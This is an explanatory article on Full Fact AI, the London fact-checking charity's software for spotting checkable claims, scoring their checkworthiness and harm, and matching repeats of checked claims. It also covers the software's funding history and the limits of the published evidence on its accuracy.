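# Full Fact AI: how a fact-checking charity's software finds and tracks claims

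## What Full Fact AI is and how it developed

Full Fact AI is software that helps fact checkers find claims worth checking and alerts them when someone repeats a claim they have already checked. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity in London, builds the software, uses it in its own newsroom and licenses it to similar organisations abroad. The charity started in 2009 by checking what British politicians said, according to the Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Grantee profile*, and widened its scope as misinformation grew.

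A fact check at Full Fact has five steps. Staff monitor public debate, choose a claim, research it, publish their findings, and ask whoever made the claim to correct it. Most other fact-checking organisations skipped the last step when Full Fact (2017) described its methods.

The software works mainly at the start and end of this process, and people do the research in between. It first gathers text from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media, splits the text into sentences and picks out those that contain something checkable. After Full Fact publishes a fact check, the software looks for repeats of the claim, which gives staff a list of people to approach for corrections. Full Fact's page about the tools describes a case in which a wellness company shared unreliable research about a "female health gap". The software alerted fact checkers to the claim and later helped them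 see how widely others had repeated it. The charity's annual review of 2025 lists corrections from the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, the Scottish government, the Lancet and the BMJ.

Full Fact adds structured data called ClaimReview to each fact check, which records in a fixed format what the claim was, who made it and what the fact checker concluded. Search engines can then pick up the result without interpreting the article. Google's Fact Check Explorer holds more than 130,000 fact checks, by Full Fact's count, and people saw them over 4 billion times in Google Search in 2019. In 2025, however, Google stopped showing fact-check labels based on ClaimReview in its ordinary search results. Full Fact criticised the change in *The web just got a little harder to trust*.

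### The 2016 roadmap

Full Fact showed a basic program for checking statistics in 2013 and began prototyping claim monitoring in late 2014. In August 2016, Mevan Babakar, who worked on the charity's digital products, and Will Moy, its director, set out a plan for turning these into a working system. *The State of Automated Factchecking* (Babakar and Moy, 2016) divided the job into four stages and sorted the tasks in each by how ready the technology was. The table shows the two ends of that scale.

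| Stage | Ready in 2016 | Not yet possible in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Twitter, emails, websites, TV subtitles | Radio and TV through speech recognition |
| Spot claims | Claims already fact checked | Handling paraphrases |
| Check claims | Claims on one subject, in precise wording, with structured data | Any claim, better than a human with the internet |
| Create and publish | Simple text from templates | Persuasive, human-friendly content |

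They argued for starting at once because campaigns keep repeating the same claims, so even a program that recognises only claims somebody has already checked can do a lot of good.

The roadmap had four products. Hawk, which monitored public debate and spotted known claims, and Trends, which charted how often a claim appeared and who was making it, were in internal testing. Stats, a proof of concept, checked statistical claims against official data. Robocheck, still a design, was to put verdicts on live television subtitles. Babakar and Moy wrote that practical automated fact checking was "months, not years, away", and thought that with enough money they could join all four products into the first fully automated fact-checking system within 12 months.

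The system in that forecast would have handled only some statistical claims and claims Full Fact had already checked. The same report described a machine that could replace everything fact checkers do as "a very long way off".

Hawk worked like a search engine in reverse. It stored queries describing claims the charity had already checked, and ran them over each new piece of text. A person had to write those queries, and it took skill to match the right sentences without also matching many wrong ones. For some claims, the method didn't work at all. Full Fact found it simpler to leave out sports news, which caused trouble because words like "deficit" can apply to a football team as well as a national budget.

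The report's design principles were more modest than its timetable: build simple tools that work and then improve them, make each do one thing well, make them scale, allow for languages other than English, and apply existing technology instead of trying to advance computer science. Babakar and Moy also preferred accurate tools to comprehensive ones. They argued that a tool that checks 10% of claims accurately is pure gain, while one that checks 20% and gets half of them wrong creates work. Both tools produce the same number of correct results, but somebody has to clear up the second tool's errors. Engineers would call this choosing precision (the share of flagged items that are right) over recall (the share of right items that the tool flags).

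### Money for Live and Trends

Google's Digital News Initiative, a fund for European journalism, gave €50,000 in 2016 for the first prototype of a claim-tracking system. Babakar later said in Google News Initiative's *Scaling fact checking with Artificial Intelligence* that few people believed in the prototype at the time. In June 2017 two philanthropic funders, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, added $500,000 for two products, Live and Trends, which Full Fact expected to release within 18 months.

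At least a month before the Brexit referendum, Full Fact had checked the Leave campaign's claim about sending £350 million a week to the European Union, but it had no way to find everyone who repeated it. Full Fact wanted Trends to record each repeat of a claim and who made it. Live would match television subtitles against the database of past checks, so that a journalist could challenge a politician on the spot. Babakar told Journalism.co.uk in *Full Fact is developing two new tools for automated fact-checking* that Live would later also pull official figures to test claims that nobody had checked before.

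Full Fact's current account of its software no longer uses the names Trends and Live. It still includes the functions of Trends and Live's matching of known claims, but no longer mentions automatic checking of new claims.

### Embeddings, BERT and generative models

Handwritten queries fail when a speaker rephrases a claim. Babakar and Moy listed paraphrase among the unsolved research problems. Most of the technical progress since then has come from language models that Full Fact adapted from other developers.

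An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a sentence. A program produces these lists so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. If each list is treated as the coordinates of a point, a computer can estimate how similar two sentences are by calculating the distance between their points. "Unemployment has fallen" and "fewer people are out of work" have no words in common, yet their points lie near each other. The point for "unemployment has risen" may also lie nearby because it is about the same topic, even though fact checkers need to distinguish it from the opposite claim.

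BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It was trained largely to predict words hidden from a sentence, using the words on both sides. From hundreds of millions of sentences in over 100 languages, it learned broad statistical patterns in how people use language. It isn't built to write replies. Engineers fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. In 2019 Full Fact fine-tuned BERT on hand-annotated sentences so that it could label the type of claim a sentence makes.

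Generative models, such as Google's Gemini, learn to continue a text and, with further training, to follow written instructions. A user can describe a task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, whereas BERT would need a labelled training set. Full Fact says this is why its newer matching system needs far fewer examples, and that the system is also easier to adapt to other languages. Conventional classifiers still have the advantage of producing consistent, predictable labels. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers*, the charity uses generative models for questions whose answer is in the text, such as who is claiming what in an article.

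### From Google's grant to Google's exit

The move to BERT coincided with a much larger grant. In May 2019 Full Fact won the Google AI Impact Challenge with Africa Check, the Argentine fact checker Chequeado and the Open Data Institute, one of 20 winners from more than 2,600 entries, according to a later update to Full Fact's *Automated Fact Checking* (2016). Research Live's *Full Fact wins Google AI grant* reports that the partners shared $2 million over three years, though Journalism.co.uk's headline, *Full Fact secures $2 million Google AI grant to fight misinformation*, attributes the whole sum to Full Fact. Google also lent seven developers for six months. Andy Dudfield, who had worked at the BBC and the Office for National Statistics, joined in 2019 to lead the team.

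At first, other fact checkers could use the tools for free. Full Fact now sells licences, though sales have never come close to covering the cost. The donor tables on Full Fact's *Funding* page show £6,000 of AI sales in 2022 and £10,822 in 2023. In 2024 a single customer, Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism (ARIJ), paid £93,474. Google's charitable fund gave £443,482 for the software that year.

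In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended or declined to renew all its support, worth over £1 million the year before. The charity suggested that Google did this because American technology companies felt a need to please the Trump administration. The sum was more than a third of Full Fact's 2024 income of £2.9 million, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, though less than half of Google's money was specifically for the AI tools. Full Fact cut 11 posts at the end of 2025, about a quarter of its staff. It owns the intellectual property in the software and has continued to develop it.

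The 2025 accounts don't yet show the full damage. Total income rose slightly, to £3,054,478, and about £360,000 of it still came from Google. Another £259,726 came through the European Fact-Checking Standards Network for Prebunking at Scale, a project to warn people about misleading narratives before they spread. Full Fact and the Spanish fact checker Maldita.es are building the project's monitoring tool, drawing on more than 40 organisations, according to Maldita.es' *Prebunking at Scale* (2025). The first version covers five European languages, and the partners plan more than 20. Faktograf, a Croatian participant, names Google.org as the project's funder in its *Prebunking at scale*, so this money also comes indirectly from Google.

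Three weeks after the announcement, Full Fact offered its tools to American newsrooms for the 2026 midterm elections, with subsidised licences and short training sessions. *The UK’s fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) reported that the AI team had eight people at that point, before the job cuts. The idea predated the crisis, since an American trust had given £38,768 in 2024 for work with US fact checkers.

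Some new funding is for a different kind of work: in mid-2026 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation granted £400,000 for the first year of a benchmark that will test how accurate and reliable the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT are. Tobitt reported that the grant would not fill the funding gap Google left.

### Who uses the tools, and with what results

Nearly all the figures on use come from Full Fact, and they are inconsistent. Full Fact (2024) counted 45 organisations in 26 countries that year. Its page on the tools still says over 40 organisations in 30 countries use them daily, and Full Fact (2025) mentions 40 countries and lists the languages as English, French and Arabic. For 2025, however, the annual review gives 29 organisations in 14 countries. The larger numbers are probably from the 2024 peak or include everyone who has ever had access. In June 2026 Full Fact (2026) wrote that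 over 40 organisations "have" used the tools, which would be true even if many of them had since stopped.

Full Fact AI processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, and fact checkers used it during 12 national elections in 2024. During that year's British campaign, it analysed over 136 million words from 142,909 articles, transcripts and posts. Full Fact reached about 217 verdicts on claims or repeated claims in the same period. However, its staff also did more than 450 hours of monitoring, and the charity doesn't say how many of the verdicts were on claims the software had found first.

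Dudfield said in Computing's *Scaling up fact checking*, an interview from the BERT period, that a quarter of the fact checks Africa Check published had started from claims that Full Fact's models identified. That is a substantial share if it held up over time, though Africa Check's staff might have found some of those claims anyway. In Ghana, the tools found 12 repeats of one false claim about how many students had benefited from free secondary schooling, across radio, YouTube and Twitter, within two weeks. This case is perhaps more persuasive, because finding repeats by hand is so tedious.

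The fullest evidence comes from the Arabic pilot, which ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARIJ's network of fact checkers. More than 25 organisations took part, and Full Fact credits the tools with leads for over 200 published articles. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports the results of surveys that 15 of the organisations answered before and after the pilot. Thirteen said the tools had significantly sped up their work. Twelve could check speeches live after the pilot, including seven that previously could not do so at all. Before the pilot, only one organisation typically needed less than an hour a day for monitoring. Afterwards, eight could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour.

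These are still reports to the supplier from users who chose to reply, with no comparison group. An organisation may have hired staff or become more practised during the same months. The Arab organisations in the pilot lost access in 2025 when Google's money stopped, and ARIJ's director general, Rawan Damen, says they have gone back to slow manual monitoring. Their output before and after the loss could have supplied a comparison, but Full Fact has published no count of their fact checks for the two periods.

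## Finding the claims worth checking

Monitoring, which Arab fact checkers have gone back to doing by hand, starts in Full Fact AI with each organisation choosing its sources. These can include news, social media and Hansard, the official record of the British parliament. The software first has to turn any speech into text. In 2018 Full Fact used broadcasters' subtitles, which contained errors. By 2021 the Live tool was transcribing Prime Minister's Questions and the *Today* radio programme in real time, according to Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* (2021). Five years earlier, Babakar and Moy had classed speech recognition for radio and TV as not yet possible.

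The software then splits the text into sentences and analyses each one separately. This keeps the work simple, but a sentence such as "It has doubled since 2010" means nothing without the one before it. Adler and Boscaini-Gilroy (2019) pointed out in *Real-time Claim Detection from News Articles and Retrieval of Semantically-Similar Factchecks* that one sentence can also contain several claims. They worked for Logically, a news aggregator in London that borrowed Full Fact's definition of a claim.

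Another program labels the whole article by topic. Full Fact chose 17 broad topics, such as health, politics and education, and trained a classifier on 10,000 articles that already had topic labels. An article can have more than one topic. Other models label who made each claim and what type of claim it is. By 2021 staff could search for, say, every claim by a Labour politician that contained a quantity.

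### Deciding what counts as a claim

During the 2015 general election, Full Fact defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but this was too vague for volunteers to apply consistently. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) replaced it with seven labels developed with the charity's fact checkers. They left topic out of the definition because choosing topics can be political. People disagree, for example, about whether drugs are a matter of crime or of health. They also left out importance because it keeps changing. Claims about the EU, for instance, became much more important after the 2016 referendum.

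Full Fact recruited eighty volunteers through its newsletter, and they labelled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of four British political TV shows. They saw each sentence with the two before it and picked one label. Most sentences went to several people, so there were 28,100 annotations in total. The table covers the 4,080 sentences on which a majority agreed, and its last column shows how well the finished classifier recognised each label.

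| Label | Example | Share of sentences | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | What do you think? | 54.8% | 0.83 |
| Other type of claim | The party promised free childcare | 23.3% | 0.57 |
| Quantity, past or present | Free schools are outperforming state schools | 9.9% | 0.79 |
| Prediction | School funding will have fallen 5% by 2019 | 4.4% | 0.37 |
| Personal experience | I can't save for a deposit | 3.0% | 0.50 |
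| Correlation or causation | Grammar schools don't aid social mobility | 2.6% | 0.21 |
| Current laws or rules | Groups led by clinicians commission local services | 1.9% | 0.07 |

The volunteers often disagreed, mostly about whether a sentence was an "other" claim or no claim. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, was 0.46.

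For the main experiment, the researchers reduced the seven labels to two. Counting only quantities as claims would have raised alpha to 0.70. They chose to count correlations, laws and predictions as well, which gave an alpha of 0.53, because fact checkers didn't want to miss claims. They grouped "other" claims with the non-claims, so the classifier's task was narrower than finding everything checkable. For example, a statement about how an MP voted counted as a non-claim, although anyone can look it up.

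The classifier uses InferSent, a Facebook program, to turn each sentence into an embedding that reflects word order. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then uses the numbers in the embedding to estimate the probability that the sentence is a claim. The researchers trained the classifier on four fifths of their data and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had used every fifth for testing. Precision was 0.88, recall 0.80 and F1 0.83.

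If a batch of text contained 100 real claims, the classifier would find 80 of them. It would flag about 91 sentences (80 divided by 0.88), so about 11 of the flags would be wrong.

Results on live television would probably be worse. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the TV sentences because too few annotators agreed, and these were presumably the hardest. They also added 766 claims from Full Fact's own database, which made up nearly half of the claims in the data and may have been tidier than live speech. The TV sentences contained about five non-claims for every claim, twice the ratio in the combined data. If the classifier made errors at the same rates on television alone, it would wrongly flag about 21 sentences for every 100 real claims, and precision would drop to 0.79.

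Konstantinovskiy and colleagues compared their classifier with two earlier systems. ClaimBuster was trained on televised American debates to score how important a statement is to check. ClaimRank was trained on the statements that nine organisations chose to check in a political debate. When rebuilt and trained on the new data, ClaimBuster reached an F1 of 0.79 and ClaimRank 0.77. The comparison is a bit unfair to both, since their designers wanted to rank claims by importance. The rebuilt ClaimRank also lacked a third of its features. Some relied on data such as applause and laughter, which the subtitles lacked, and others relied on who was speaking, which Full Fact can't use to select claims if it wants to remain impartial.

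Averaging ready-made embeddings of the individual words, a much cruder method, did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using embeddings in general rather than InferSent in particular. Adler and Boscaini-Gilroy later reached 0.89 on news articles with a newer embedding from Google. Their articles were probably easier, because a baseline that used only word frequencies scored 0.84 on them, against 0.70 on Full Fact's data.

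Full Fact built the classifier into Live, which printed detected claims in bold. In four live sessions, the classifier detected every claim that fact checkers highlighted by hand. This is encouraging, though the fact checkers could presumably see the bold type while they were choosing. Somebody still watched the whole programme or read the full transcript in case the classifier missed a claim. The clearest benefit was in skimming, as some staff began to look through transcripts outside their own subject, which they had never had time to do before.

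### BERT and the ten claim types

The 2018 classifier was good at identifying quantities but poor at most other kinds of claim when it had to distinguish between the seven labels. It recognised 27% of predictions and 4% of statements about laws, as might be expected with only 78 examples about laws. Nyariki reported that Full Fact had tens of thousands of annotations for the 2019 BERT version.

The software now gives a sentence one or more of ten labels, including quantity, personal and prediction, according to Full Fact's *playgroup* (2026), a set of notes on a sample of the software's output. Allowing several labels makes sense because a sentence like "She said she voted to keep free school meals" is both a quotation and a voting record. The 2018 volunteers could pick only one label for it.

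Full Fact says filtering by these labels reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. Predictions counted as claims in 2018, but the filter now removes them because nobody can verify today whether, for example, the economy will grow next year. The company Logically removed predictions for the same reason, along with personal anecdotes.

The filter could still drop claims that can be checked. One of the 2018 examples of a prediction cites the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, as forecasting a 5% fall in school funding. A fact checker can't verify the fall yet but can easily verify whether the institute forecast it. Full Fact's descriptions of the BERT classifier give no precision or recall, so it's unclear how often the filter drops such claims or how much the classifier improved on its predecessor.

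### Scoring checkworthiness

Tens of thousands of sentences are still far too many to read, so the software scores each claim for checkworthiness. This is a change from 2018, when Konstantinovskiy and colleagues called importance an editorial judgement that fact checkers should make, not software. Scores run from 1 to 5, or slightly above, and depend on the topic and on which organisation is using the tools, so the same sentence can rank differently in different newsrooms.

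Full Fact has published code for producing such scores. In Full Fact's *PASTEL*, Gemini receives a sentence with a series of yes/no questions. One asks whether a person who believed the claim might come to physical harm, and another asks whether many people would find it credible. The model can also take account of the claim type. A linear regression turns the answers into a score:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢaᵢ

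Here s is the score and w₀ is a starting value. Each aᵢ is the answer to one question, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and wᵢ is that question's weight.

Suppose, using invented numbers and claims, that the starting value is 1.2 and the formula adds 1.9 if a claim could harm health, 0.8 if it is widely believed, and 0.5 if it is about a quantity. If all three apply to "Half of patients can replace their blood pressure tablets with beetroot juice", it scores 1.2 + 1.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 4.4. "The council opened three libraries last year" contains a quantity and is easy to believe but poses no risk to health, so it scores 2.5. The formula doesn't cap the total at 5, which is probably why some real scores are higher.

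The regression uses sentences that already have checkworthiness scores and finds the weights that bring its results closest to those scores. Full Fact also has scripts that compare potentially millions of sets of questions to find a good one. A user can trace a high score to particular answers, which is an advantage over asking Gemini for a number outright. But the weights reflect the priorities of whoever scored the training sentences, and those priorities can go out of date, which was one of the objections to scoring importance in 2018.

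Researchers at the University of Sheffield originally invented PASTEL to predict whether a news article was misinformation (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals*). A language model answered questions about 19 warning signs, such as missing evidence, emotional language or a clickbait title, and a statistical method combined the answers without using any articles that people had labelled true or false. PASTEL performed 38.3% better than asking the model directly for a verdict. It reached 86.7% of the performance of the best system trained on human labels, and beat that system by 63% when the training and test articles came from different fields.

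Full Fact kept the idea of combining yes/no answers and changed almost everything else. Its version scores single sentences instead of articles, learns from scored examples, and predicts whether a claim deserves attention instead of whether it is true. The Sheffield results are therefore weak evidence of how well Full Fact's version works. Full Fact's scripts include cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, so the charity can measure how closely the scores match its examples, but it gives no such figures with the code.

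### Raphael and health claims in video

Health claims in long videos are a particular problem for fact checkers, who can't watch everything. Full Fact and Google developed a prototype for them, which downloads YouTube captions and uses Gemini to pick out the claims. Full Fact's *Raphael health misinformation project* describes three types of model:

- The simple model returns a list of harmful health claims.
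- The explanation model returns health claims with a label, such as "high harm" or "cites study", that predicts how checkworthy each one is and why.
- The multi-label model describes several features of each claim, such as how readable it is and whether it recommends an action.

Developers can fine-tune these models, which takes about 45 minutes, or put the examples in the prompt, which is quicker for trying out different wordings. Every prompt starts by telling Gemini that it is a specialist health fact checker that would rather say it doesn't know than risk being wrong.

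The program then calculates a score from the multi-label model's output. It multiplies each label's value by the weight of its feature and adds up the results. Totals can range from −435 to 310. A claim is "not worth checking" if it scores up to 100, "may be worth checking" from 101 to 200, and "worth checking" from 201. The lowest band covers more than 70% of the range, but that doesn't show how many claims fall into it. Developers can edit these values and weights in a file, unlike the weights in PASTEL, which come from a regression.

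Full Fact has since described a similar tool that ranks the parts of a video transcript that make specific health claims, give specific advice or use emotive language. The tool found serious vaccine misinformation in a popular two-hour podcast. Fact checkers still watch the relevant parts before deciding whether to check a claim. As with PASTEL, Full Fact gives no accuracy figures with the Raphael code, and one successful case isn't enough to tell how many harmful passages the tool missed in other videos.

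### Estimating harm

For some users, the software also ranks claims by potential harm. Nyariki reported that it weighs how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. These factors come from Peter Cunliffe-Jones, founder of Africa Check, who studied 250 inaccurate or misleading claims to see how those that led to harm differed from similar ones that didn't.

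*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) sets out three questions for fact checkers to ask in order. The first is whether the claim, if believed, would create a substantially false understanding. A report that gets the model of a crashed plane wrong would not. The second is whether enough people believe the claim to cause a specific harm. One believer was enough for the armed attack on a Washington pizzeria that a conspiracy theory had linked to child abuse, but a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands. The third is whether the believers have the means and motivation to act. Harm here means verifiable injury, such as illness, violence or financial loss, and not passing anger. A few false claims can do damage even if nobody believes them, for example when they are used as clickbait to spread a computer virus.

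Software can't easily copy this procedure because it has to rank claims before anyone has checked them, while fact checkers answer the first question with evidence from a finished fact check. It's unclear how the software estimates "how wrong" a claim is, especially as Full Fact says it never asks a model whether a claim is true. The software may also combine the answers differently. Under Cunliffe-Jones's questions, a claim that fails one question, for example because nobody believes it, usually goes no further. In a weighted sum like PASTEL's, a high mark for harm can make up for a low mark for believability.

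Even the manual version is fairly new. University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers studied a six-month trial and found that this version can help focus resources on the most urgent claims, according to CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*. Cunliffe-Jones belongs to CAMRI, a University of Westminster institute. He lists two tests still to come: whether different fact checkers apply the criteria consistently, and whether the predicted harms happen.

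Full Fact and the University of Westminster used the model in a study funded through the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, including videos, audio, images and chatbot answers. Of these, 94 gave a substantially false or misleading understanding. Separately, 46 of the 112 had caused or contributed to a specific harm or had the potential to, while the other 66 had little or no such potential. At least 48 of the 94 misleading items were therefore unlikely to cause specific harm, which is a good reason to rank by harm as well as falsity.

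People probably did the ratings. The executive summary credits them only to "our analysis", but Cunliffe-Jones, who mentions the study, describes the model as a set of judgements that fact checkers make. The study therefore doesn't test Full Fact's automated harm scores, for which the charity has published no accuracy figures. The 112 items were selected examples, so the 41% with potential for harm isn't an estimate for AI fakes in general.

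Such fakes now make up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). This is a problem because the software works mainly on sentences and can find a fake picture only if somebody writes or talks about it.

### The morning list

Each morning, fact checkers see a list of the highest-scoring claims, grouped by topic. They can also search everything the software has collected, which helps when a claim makes sense only in context. Full Fact hasn't published how many of the listed claims its staff check. It also hasn't published a review of low-scoring sentences, which would show what the list leaves out.

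The best evidence that the list can work is a case in which it alerted a fact checker to misreporting of a study on prostate cancer screening. The fact checker contacted the study's author, who corrected their own report and got in touch with a newspaper, which then corrected its coverage.

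## Recognising repeats of a checked claim

A correction in one newspaper doesn't stop other people from repeating the claim. Kate Wilkinson, the product manager for Full Fact AI, gave an example in PoliticsHome's *New AI Tool Lets You Test Whether Politicians Repeat False Claims*. As prime minister, Boris Johnson said employment was higher than before the pandemic. This was true only of people on payrolls, a count that leaves out the self-employed. After Full Fact checked the claim, the software found many MPs repeating it.

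Repeats also take little work to deal with, because fact checkers have already done the research and can go straight to asking for a correction. They need a new article only if the claim has changed, the old fact check is out of date or the new occasion is important in itself.

### What counts as a repeat

Full Fact's *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021) defines two claims as matching if they have the same truth conditions. This means that no possible state of the world would make one true and the other false. If V is the set of checked claims and U the set of new ones, the software has to find a v in V and a u in U such that

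t(v) = t(u)

where t(c) stands for the truth condition of a claim c.

Two Facebook posts by Labour MPs are a good example of matching claims, because if one is wrong, so is the other. Josh MacAlister wrote "More than 24,000 people with no right to be here deported", according to Full Fact's *Labour MP corrects claim about migrant ‘deportations’* (2025). Two weeks later, David Taylor wrote "We've already deported 24,000+ individuals with no right to be here", according to Full Fact's *Second Labour MP corrects social media claim about number of migrants ‘deported’* (2025).

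Two almost identical sentences can make different claims. Full Fact gives the example of "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" and the same sentence with Emmanuel Macron's name instead. The first could be true even if Macron never said this.

Most wording is a little ambiguous, so Full Fact treats a sentence as repeating a checked claim if their truth conditions are approximately equal. Sometimes a sentence's meaning also depends on the rest of the article.

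Some claims match in only one direction. Suppose fact checkers have found that inflation is not "about 3%". It can't be "exactly 2.9%" either, so one article rebuts both claims. But if they have found that inflation is about 3%, they still don't know whether it is exactly 2.9%. Full Fact's definition post doesn't account for this second case and suggests that the old article could confirm the more precise claim as well as reject it.

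### How the software compares two sentences

Full Fact's *How we're using AI to scale up global fact checking* (2020) describes a plan to train a BERT-style model to predict whether two sentences matched, and then to count the numbers, people and organisations they shared. Later versions also compared both overall meaning and specific details.

The software first turns both sentences into embeddings. By 2021 it used Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT adapted to produce embeddings of whole sentences. It then compares the directions of the two embeddings, treating each as an arrow:

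cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|)

To get a·b, the program multiplies each number in one embedding by the number in the same position in the other, and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by the lengths of the two arrows, |a| and |b|, so that only the angle between them affects the result. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the Johnson sentence had the embedding (2, 6, 3) and the Macron sentence (3, 6, 2). These numbers are invented, and real embeddings are far longer. Then a·b is 6 + 36 + 6 = 48 and each arrow is 7 long. The cosine is therefore 48/49, or about 0.98, which means the sentences are almost identical on this measure alone.

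Full Fact found that comparing embeddings often mixed up different people or places in this way, so it added two components. Entity recognition picks out names and numbers. In the example, it would find that the sentences share "2%" but name different people. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Full Fact doesn't explain how it uses these labels, but they could help the program compare verbs with verbs and names with names.

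The 2021 version of the software also compared topics. This would separate a football team's deficit from a government's, but it wouldn't help with the Johnson and Macron sentences, because both are about inflation. *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims* (Corney, 2022) lists another measure, BM25, a formula that search engines use to score shared words, with more weight for rare ones. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so they would probably score highly on that too.

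A small neural network, trained on pairs that people have labelled, then combines the measurements into a probability that the sentences match. For the Macron sentence it might return 0.05 despite the cosine of 0.98, because few training pairs with different names were matches. A fixed rule that rejected every such pair would be simpler, but it would reject true matches in which one sentence uses "Boris Johnson" and the other uses "the prime minister".

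MacAlister's corrected post, in which he changed only "deported" to "removed", is a harder test. Both versions contain the same number and no names, so entity recognition can't distinguish them. The network would have to learn that this change of verb matters.

### Training on more examples, and then on fewer

The first version learned from a small set of examples labelled by staff, and Full Fact admits it was far from perfect. In autumn 2021 the charity asked its supporters for help. Over 4,000 people helped to match 250,000 claims, according to Full Fact's *How thousands of helpers are training up our fact checking AI* (2022). Corney mentions only thousands of pairs, so the 250,000 figure probably counts individual answers, with many people judging each pair.

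One new match involved the Highway Code, the British rules for road users. Full Fact had checked a claim that turning drivers must give way to cyclists on both sides. A newspaper told motorists that cyclists could now pass them on the right and the left in slow or stationary traffic. Although the wording was quite different, the retrained version found this sentence, which the old version had missed.

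However, this isn't a match by Full Fact's definition, because a rule could let cyclists pass a queue of cars without giving them priority when the cars turn. Full Fact counted it as one because readers of the newspaper might find the fact check useful. That is sensible for a newsroom, but any measure of the software's accuracy then depends on whether a match means a sentence that makes the same claim or one for which an old fact check is relevant.

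The main advantage of the generative model that Full Fact added later is that it avoids the slow work of collecting thousands of new labels for each new language. The charity says such models are effective at answering "Do these two claims mean essentially the same?" In the Macron case, the correct answer is no because the speakers differ. Nyariki reported that the newer models also catch paraphrases that older systems would miss.

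Outside research supports the point about examples. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (2025) tested four generative models, including a version of Gemini, on deciding whether one fact check could settle two claims. The models received a few examples or none. The researchers found that methods from similar, better-established tasks could work for claim matching. They did not test Full Fact's software.

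Full Fact hasn't described how the old and new parts work together. Asking a generative model about every possible pair would be slow and expensive, so the cheaper measurements presumably produce a shortlist first.

### Millions of comparisons and a few matches

In 2021 Full Fact compared 40 to 80 recent fact checks with up to 100,000 sentences a day, or 4 to 8 million comparisons. Full Fact's slides *Bad information ruins lives* (2021) give the number of true matches as 0 to 10 a day. By 2025 Full Fact was making 10 million comparisons a day and finding only dozens of true matches, according to the newsletter News Machines, which reported on a talk by David Corney, Full Fact's senior data scientist.

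When true matches are this rare, even a very low error rate can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose 10 million comparisons contain 30 true matches, and the software finds all 30 but also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other pairs. It would produce about 10,000 false alerts. Only about one alert in 330 would be right, and staff would be better off without the alerts.

For half the alerts to be right, the software could make only 30 false matches in 10 million. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because a program that never sent an alert would be right about 99.9997% of the time.

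A rate of 3 in a million is less daunting than it sounds, because most pairs are on unrelated subjects. A program can easily tell a sentence about a football transfer from a fact check about hospital waiting lists. Most errors will come from the far fewer pairs on the same subject, where a different name, date or verb can change the claim.

Full Fact also has people review possible matches, rather than sending every one straight to a politician. In 2021 its Digest tool listed the most likely matches for each fact check. If staff looked at the top five sentences for each of 60 fact checks, they would read 300 pairs a day, however many millions the software had compared. But they would miss any true match further down the list.

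Full Fact's descriptions of the matcher give no precision or recall figures for any version. Full Fact says that adding entities and the neural network made it "far more accurate" and that the volunteers' labels improved its precision, but doesn't say by how much. The nearest thing to a public result is a count from the 2024 general election. Full Fact ran the matcher on 76,663 Facebook posts by parliamentary candidates and found 311 instances of six misleading claims.

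| Claim | Instances found | After the fact check |
|---|---|---|
| Labour would raise working families' taxes by £2,000 | 188 | 111 |
| Labour's net zero plan would cut energy bills by £300 | 43 | 8 |
| Conservative plans would add £4,800 to mortgage payments | 39 | 29 |
| 7.8 million people are on NHS waiting lists | 26 | 26 |
| Families are £5,883 worse off under Rishi Sunak | 9 | 1 |
| The Scottish Child Payment keeps 100,000 children out of poverty | 6 | 5 |

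Of the 311 instances, 180 came after Full Fact had published its check, which is a good reason to track repeats. The count is weaker evidence of the software's accuracy, because Full Fact doesn't report how many suggested matches were wrong or how many repeats the software missed. All six claims also contain a distinctive number, which probably makes them easier to find than a vague claim that crime is getting worse.

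### When the truth changes

Even a perfect match can lead to the wrong conclusion if the facts have changed. In 2021 Full Fact noted that "inflation is 2.5%" had been true in the UK for five months of the previous ten years. A fact check that correctly rejected the sentence one month could be wrong the next. Comparing new sentences only with recent fact checks reduces this risk, but staff still have to check the date and the latest figures before they contact anyone.

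Conversely, the number can change while the mistake stays the same. Politicians often describe the number of cases on the NHS waiting list as a number of people, although some patients are waiting for more than one treatment. When the Conservatives left office in 2024, there were 7.6 million cases but only about 6.4 million patients. The number of cases changes from month to month, so a matcher that required identical numbers would soon stop finding the error. According to Full Fact's *Josh MacAlister corrects waiting list claim* (2024), the charity's software detected the error over 50 times in a year.

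### Alerts during live events

During Prime Minister's Questions or a televised debate, the software transcribes speech live and compares it with past fact checks. If a politician repeats a checked claim, the software alerts fact checkers, who can respond while people are still watching. Fact checkers have much less time than usual to judge whether the match is right, and a transcription error in a name or number could make the software report a false match or miss a real one.

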